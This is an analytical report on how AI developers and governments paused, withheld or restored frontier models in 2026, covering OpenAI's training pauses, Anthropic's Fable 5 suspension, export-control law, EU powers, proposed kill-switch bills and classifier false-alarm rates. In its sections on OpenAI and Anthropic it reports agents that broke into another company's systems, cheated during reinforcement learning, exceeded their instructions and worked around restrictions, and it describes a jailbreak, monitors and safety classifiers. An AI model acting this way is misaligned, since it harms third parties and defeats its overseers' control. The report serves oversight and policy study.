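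Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Models use tools during this stage, as they do in tests, so the same kinds of problems can occur. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models in the intrusion. One agent, asked to recreate a program, had broken into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the scoring system rewarded the agent. Pausing reinforcement learning therefore addressed a likely cause of the behaviour, whereas blocking the network addressed only its effects.

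OpenAI resumed work in a sensible order, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first restored a restricted way to run code, presumably because so much research depends on it. Staff then checked whether each workload could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems before other work. It kept the largest run on hold while it used smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

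OpenAI hasn't published the checklist for individual workloads, the number that failed, or the names of those who approved the workloads. In its technical report, it promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems and approving restoration, which suggests that those rights had been unclear in July. The Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings on the new controls. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

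The clearest improvement is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when they aren't sure whether an alarm is real. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop a run. Now, if the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

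The 30-minute rule might not have covered the June incident, because that alert came from an ordinary security tool and the rule applies to alerts from the new monitoring system. OpenAI says the new system would have paged its staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was also building tools to halt all tests of one type across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. By November it could stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. That removes most of the technical delay, but the delay in June and July came from people, who took weeks to decide to stop.

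### Did OpenAI keep its promise about Critical models?

On 7 August, during the investigation, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the intrusion, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

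The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. One can defend this as compliance, since the company had by then defined stricter requirements and the model had not yet been confirmed as Critical. But the 2025 framework describes safeguards only for the High level, so OpenAI was writing the Critical standard while deciding whether it had met it.

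OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but two weeks later it still rated Astra under the 2025 definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and judged it safe enough to release, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Without production safeguards, OpenAI's existing GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, compared with none for Astra.

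That result supports OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI designed the test and chose the pass mark. The framework allows this, and it leaves the most important question, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, to the advisory group's judgement and the chief executive's approval.

### The second pause

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes the Associated Press report, in which OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

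This condition is much looser than the ones OpenAI described in August. It doesn't specify the safeguards, what evidence would show that they worked, or who must be confident in them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when or why the pause ended. Training had presumably resumed by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, but that document can't show which safeguard persuaded OpenAI to restart.

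The second pause also raises doubts about the first restart. OpenAI had resumed its largest run on 28 August, four weeks before it stopped training again. The incidents it disclosed in September dated from the summer, so they may show only that OpenAI was still finding out what its agents had done, not that the new controls had failed. But a company that restarts before it has finished searching its logs can't know whether it has fixed every kind of misbehaviour. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September and that the number was still rising. Reuters also reported that company lawyers had discouraged investigators from widening their search beyond Hugging Face, which OpenAI denies.

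Anthropic responded to a similar problem with a narrower measure. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This let testing continue, though presumably with less realistic tasks, and didn't depend on the models behaving well.

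### How halting internal work differs from suspending a product

The most obvious difference is who loses access. OpenAI's halts delayed its own researchers, and the company reported no effect on the availability of its products. It still had to inform the companies whose systems its agents had entered, and some of those companies heard late.

Finding everything that has to stop is harder for an internal research model than for a public one. A public model has a name and customers reach it through known addresses, but a research model exists in many saved versions, called checkpoints, and in other models trained from it. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. Two days later it stopped all remaining training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint that had been getting little traffic.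 A developer that can switch off its public service in minutes may need more than a week to be sure it has stopped a research model.

Research models often run with fewer safeguards too, because testers want to know what a model can do without them. This is why OpenAI could suspend the research model but keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the intrusion. The version sold to customers had classifiers, standing instructions and a system that reviewed its actions. OpenAI found that these safeguards could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

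Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 because someone had bypassed its safeguards, although nobody knew of any resulting harm. OpenAI, by contrast, kept Sol on sale after it had helped break into another company, because its safeguards had been switched off during the break-in. Both decisions can be right under the added-risk test, since what matters for customers is the model with its safeguards on. But OpenAI's case for keeping Sol online depends on tests it ran itself after the break-in.

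Outsiders can see when a public model stops. Simon Willison's script recorded the minute Fable 5 stopped. But nobody outside OpenAI could check that a training run had stopped, or that the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August. For internal halts, the public depends on what the company publishes or on outside investigators it lets in.

### Two models held back

OpenAI and Google each held back a new model in the last week of September. On 28 September OpenAI said it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had cleared the first Astra for release despite its Critical rating, so such a rating alone can't have been the reason. The new model must have fallen short on its safeguards or its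 behaviour.

Two days later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to selected users for the time being, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same with its Mythos models. A limited release lets the developer gather evidence from real use and widen access gradually. If something goes wrong, the developer has few customers to disconnect.

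Holding a model back is easier than suspending it, partly because the frameworks set a different burden of proof for each. OpenAI's advisers must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before a model is released, but after release the company starts to review them only when it has evidence that they are failing. If nobody was sure whether the safeguards were sufficient, an unreleased model would therefore stay in the laboratory and a public one would stay online. Some difference is justified because customers come to depend on a public model. But an attacker could do the same harm whether the doubts about the safeguards arose before or after release, so the difference should reflect only the disruption that a suspension would cause.

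Customers also complain less about a model they never had, which makes a developer more willing to be cautious but gives it less need to explain itself. "Didn't quite meet the bar" is a thin explanation for withholding a product, and OpenAI could hardly have given it to hundreds of millions of people who had just lost access to a model.

A withheld model can still do harm. The research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. If a developer keeps using a withheld model for its own research, withholding it protects the public from misuse by customers but not from what the model does during tests. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore needed the internal controls as much as a released model, and perhaps more if its behaviour was what fell short.

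### Money and trust

There is direct evidence that competition weakens promises. Anthropic cited it as a reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals into its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing in August to sell shares to the public. Delaying new models is awkward at such a time. That month Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. That conclusion may well be correct, but Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching it.

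Safety measures also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the intrusion at $4 million to $15 million. Those sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay to its research probably cost more, though OpenAI has described it only as a "great cost".

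OpenAI slowed down even though its main rival didn't, which is evidence for the opposite incentive. Altman wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI paused training twice, withheld a model, and let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour and publish their own findings. A visible pause may also have been good business after an intrusion that had alarmed customers and governments, since protecting the company's reputation called for much the same steps as protecting the public.

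These motives are hard to tell apart because OpenAI never had to choose between safety and its current income. Forlini reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the pause. The pause slowed research somewhat and delayed some future sales, but subscriptions kept working. Suspending a popular model for weeks would be a much harder test of the company's priorities. Anthropic did that in June only under a government order, and had argued against it that afternoon.

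A developer willing to pause if its rivals did might still refuse to pause alone. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. OpenAI did slow down alone over the summer, but only for weeks, and much of its work continued. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless asked for ways to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries".

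## Can a government order a model withdrawn?

In practice, a government can order a model withdrawn. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, though no court has ruled on whether the department had the authority to send it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had an explicit power to make a developer withdraw a model, but it doesn't appear to have used it. Two bills introduced in Congress in July would give the US government a similar power, with limits and appeals that the June letter lacked.

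### How the June order worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters can use to check whether they need a licence.

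BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia received one in 2025.

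HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The letter required a licence to send the models out of the United States, send them between foreign countries, transfer them within a foreign country, or release them to a "foreign person" inside the United States. The last of these is a deemed export. If a company gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so Anthropic's employees with green cards could keep working on the models, but colleagues on work visas could not.

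Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

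The government could argue that a ban covering only China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada. Lutnick doesn't seem to have argued this in the letter. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

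The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It supports a worldwide requirement better because it isn't tied to a list of hostile countries. But the four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June understood the same section to require consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. They asked whether he had done either.

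The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it. Meanwhile, Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal. During the suspension, the company updated its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer takes as an attempt to prepare for compliance.

### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

These provisions help the government only if Anthropic was exporting something. Fable 5 users typed prompts, and Anthropic's servers sent back replies. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law to control this kind of exchange unprecedented.

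*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) appeared three days after the order, before the order's text was public. It distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and any use of the running model. Weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

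Use of the running model is much harder to classify as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS has defined release narrowly. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user doesn't see the weights, the source code or any description of how Anthropic built the model.

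BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for years and that were still on the BIS website in June. If running a program on someone else's server doesn't export the program, it's hard to see why sending a question to Fable 5 would export Fable 5.

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. This evidence is only suggestive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what existing law covers, and this one had not become law.

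Rozenshtein supplied the government's most interesting argument, which is about the model's outputs. The export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build such software, Anthropic has arguably given that person controlled technology. The objection that the user had only potential access would not apply, because the user would have already received the information.

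This argument works for a particular dangerous answer, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its answers about cooking and tax returns. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify that as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides already disagreed about. According to the Harvard essay, Lutnick named the models, not their outputs, and didn't identify any controlled item that those outputs would help someone build. Answers a model hasn't yet written are also, at most, something a user could get.

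Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic could hardly deny the danger, since it has complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source.

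That reply is strong for foreign nationals inside the United States. Someone who receives object code has a working copy of the program, while a Fable 5 user does not. The reply is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion applies to deemed exports, and shipping object code out of the country can still need a licence. But distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk of it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious users more readily than a ban on all foreign users.

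An even more basic problem is whether a model is a controlled item at all. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes the irony that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are released. A foreigner therefore needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question, but not to download an entire open model.

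One of the weaker arguments against the order is the Harvard essay's suggestion that Anthropic could have used an exception for widely disseminated software. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them received a copy, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic had disseminated it. The company also can't easily claim this exception while arguing that it released nothing to its users.

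Based on the published arguments, the critics have the better case about ordinary users. The government's case is strongest on model weights and foreign employees, but the jailbreak Amazon reported involved neither. Rozenshtein was more generous, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Other laws would not have helped Lutnick much more. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the Harvard essay points out that the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical abilities that worry it and publish a temporary entry on the control list. That would take longer, but every developer would know what was restricted, and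 the rule would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

### Congress and a customer ask for reasons

The House members asked Lutnick twelve questions. Among other things, they requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the bodies that had carried them out. They asked whether other public models, including open ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what criteria Anthropic had to meet before it could restore the models, and who in the administration would decide. Commerce doesn't appear to have published a reply.

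In July, BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, testified at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about the warning from Amazon's chief executive. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that this was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing body for AI models, not BIS.

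Amazon's warning reached the Treasury Secretary on 11 June and Lutnick's letter went out the next afternoon, so the government either assessed the jailbreak in about a day or relied largely on what it already knew about the model. Kessler's answer did not confirm either possibility. CAISI may have assessed what the model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards, but nobody has published such an assessment.

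The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said they don't have to approve an is-informed letter and hadn't reviewed this one. So Commerce could impose the licence requirement alone, while an application for a licence would have gone to the other three departments for review. Letting Commerce act alone may make sense when a shipment of chips is about to leave port, but it's harder to defend for a product with hundreds of millions of potential users, especially since other parts of the government were using Anthropic's models and had an interest in the outcome.

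Members of both parties were unhappy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

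Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

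Legion had good reason to focus on the limits of the statute. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export-control decisions from most of the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, including the rule against arbitrary decisions. A plaintiff therefore has to show that Commerce went beyond the Act or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it overreacted.

Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored international access, so the judge never had to decide the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". This could easily happen again, because an order that lasts under three weeks will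 usually end before a court can rule on it, and the company with the most at stake has strong reasons to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a client, but if every developer follows it, nobody will find out whether these orders are legal.

Ending the order in private also drew criticism. According to MeriTalk, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported on 31 July that some analysts thought the decision to lift the controls lacked transparency. It said Congress could increase oversight, pass new legislation, or wait for the courts to resolve the government's disputes with Anthropic. Congress would learn little about export controls by waiting, because Legion's case was no longer before the courts and the remaining lawsuits concerned the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

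### Voluntary testing and GPT-5.6

The letter contrasted with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, on 2 June 2026. The order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials would test the models' hacking abilities and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the order also created a voluntary clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The order expressly created no licensing or pre-approval requirement.

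OpenAI was the first developer affected. In late June the administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, beginning with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI agreed, and announced on 26 June that it was starting with trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

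Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on the same day. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were then both open only to partners known to the government, although OpenAI had received a request and Anthropic a legal order. Anthropic's customers were worse off because they had lost a product they were using, while OpenAI's were waiting for a new one. By late July OpenAI was selling a GPT-5.6 model to the public.

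It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. At the July hearing, Democratic representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. His reply was close to a threat. A request backed by an is-informed letter may get results as quickly as an order, but the government doesn't have to put its reasons in writing, and a company that agrees has no decision to appeal.

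Submitting to the tests doesn't protect a company either. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before release and still received the letter three days after launch.

### The European Commission's power

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch". The EU gained a similar ability seven weeks after the June order, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

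Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its obligations under the Act, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figures for the Commission's new powers in general.

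The Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in EU product-safety law. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain what remedies the developer has, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards.

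Article 93 oddly applies the stricter test to the milder measure. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it requests risk reduction, but withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. The general EU principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from withdrawing a model when a better filter would be enough. A developer could also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but bringing a case doesn't by itself suspend the decision.

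The Commission has so far only talked about using this power. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

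A recall would have been a poor remedy for the worst of those incidents, the Hugging Face intrusion. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never put on the market, so the Commission had nothing to withdraw. A demand for better containment during testing would have been more useful.

The Commission is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that size can investigate a few models thoroughly, but it probably couldn't test a jailbreak overnight without help from the developer or other governments.

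An EU withdrawal order would be easier to carry out than the June order, because a developer could comply by blocking only users in the EU, as OpenAI did with users in Italy in 2023. People elsewhere would keep access to the model.

### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two of the four House members who had written to Lutnick each introduced a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither bill appears to have become law.

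The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether the developer has released it or only uses it internally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order would require a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a full written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

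Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to end it once the developer met those conditions. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

The bill sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the danger is that the model helps someone build a cyberweapon, only help "not otherwise publicly available" counts. The definition therefore includes the added-risk standard, so a comparison like the one Anthropic ran on weaker models would become central to the legal case.

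Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut off an AI system after certain incidents, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents that would qualify: an AI system kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million in damage without anyone intending it, sabotages a lawful order to shut it down, hides an ability from the people monitoring it, or escapes their control.

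The bill would also require large developers to maintain the technical means to do this. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening, but OpenAI needed more than a week to find and stop every copy of its research model. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* from Rep. Lieu's office would let the government check compliance through audits and on-site inspections. According to PolicyRisk, developers would also have to tell affected users when practicable and preserve the weights, so the model could be restored later.

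### How the routes would have handled 12 June

The table compares the routes by how much warning a developer gets, what reasons it receives, how widely the measure applies and how the developer can object.

| Route | Notice | Reasons | Reach | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is-informed letter (used in June 2026) | None required | Legal provisions and a general risk, without evidence | All foreign nationals worldwide, with no end date | Apply for a licence, or sue on narrow grounds |
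| Voluntary request (used for GPT-5.6) | Talks before the launch | None published | Delays a new model; existing users lose nothing | None, though the company can refuse and take its chances |
| AI Act, Article 93 (in force, apparently unused) | Normally at least ten working days | Exact grounds | The EU market, with milder measures available | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | Written basis and conditions for ending the order | Catastrophic risks only, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Quick hearing, then federal court |
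| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The company objects after the order | A determination, with a report to Congress | From a slowdown to a full shutdown, after a serious incident | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days, then court |

Under the AI Act's ordinary procedure, Anthropic would have had until 26 June to respond, the day Lutnick began relaxing his controls. Fable 5 would have stayed online in the meantime. The Commission could have used the exception for urgent cases, but it would still have had to give Anthropic its exact grounds, and the company's main complaint that night was that it had received none.

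Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to find that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. He could hardly have based that finding on the Amazon report as Anthropic describes it. If the government had stronger evidence, the bill would have made him rely on it at a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't have applied, because nobody had reported any harm and the model hadn't escaped anyone's control.

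The is-informed letter does badly on all four counts, but a government needs some way to act within hours. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, ten working days would have been far too long to wait. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is the best available option, since it lets the government act just as fast but requires it to explain itself within weeks. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover harms below the catastrophic threshold. A jailbreak that helped criminals shut down one hospital after another might never threaten 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and an official who wanted to stop it would have to find another law.

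That law could well be the one Lutnick used. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it doesn't clearly prevent Commerce from sending another is-informed letter for the reason Lutnick gave in June, that foreign military intelligence might get hold of a model. When he lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them. Unless Congress or a court settles what counts as an export, another developer could receive the same kind of letter.

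## What has to be shown before a model returns?

In June 2026 neither US law nor any industry standard set out what a developer had to show before restoring a suspended model. A sensible list would contain five kinds of condition:

- a repair of the reported fault
- a test of the repair by someone other than the developer
- a staged return, so that problems surface while few people have access
- closer monitoring afterwards
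- a stated ground for suspending the model again

The case for Fable 5's return was strongest on the repair, which Anthropic described in some detail, and weakest on the grounds for suspending it again, which nobody has defined. A US government body tested the repair, but only Anthropic has reported the result. Mythos 5 returned in stages, while Fable 5 became available to the whole public at once. Anthropic also promised closer monitoring and has since published some of the findings.

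### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic reported that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

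Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, explains how its cyber classifiers work. A probe, a small detector that uses the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this language model on examples of forbidden exchanges, added variants that imitated the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, because it thinks these are what make widespread abuse possible. The classifier of June 2026 presumably worked in much the same way, though Anthropic had less than three weeks to build it.

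The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts it had tried, or whether its testers had changed their wording after each failure, as a real attacker would. CyberScoop reported that a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 had also alarmed officials, and Anthropic gave no figure for that method. The 99% figure also doesn't measure the share of all harmful requests that the safeguards stop. Anthropic doesn't intend to block every request related to hacking, because it wants to allow some work that defenders need.

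An attacker can keep trying even with Amazon's technique. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of getting through at least once. The attacker's real odds are probably worse, because a classifier that recognises a prompt will often recognise a reworded copy, and 69 blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. If Anthropic is right about the cases that get through, the attacker wouldn't gain much from them.

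Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier it used to repair Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Anthropic told users on X that some of these tasks would go to Opus 4.8 "in the near term", but it did not say how many.

### Why most alarms are false

Most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, users send one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. That is 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only one blocked request in 203 is harmful.

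The table keeps the same million requests and changes only the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 29,997 | 99 | 1 in 304 |
| 2% | 19,998 | 99 | 1 in 203 |
| 0.8% | 7,999 | 99 | 1 in 82 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | About 1 in 2 |

After an incident, a developer will be tempted to make the classifier stricter. In this example, catching every harmful request would stop one more per million requests. If that raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 2% to 3%, the classifier would also block about 10,000 more of them. That may be worthwhile if the one harmful request would have produced an attack on a power grid, but it isn't if the request would have found a flaw that a small, cheap model can find too.

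In this example, a developer can't ban everyone who triggers the classifier, because nearly all of them are innocent and no staff could review 20,000 conversations for every million requests. Answering with a weaker model is a sensible compromise, since innocent users still get an answer.

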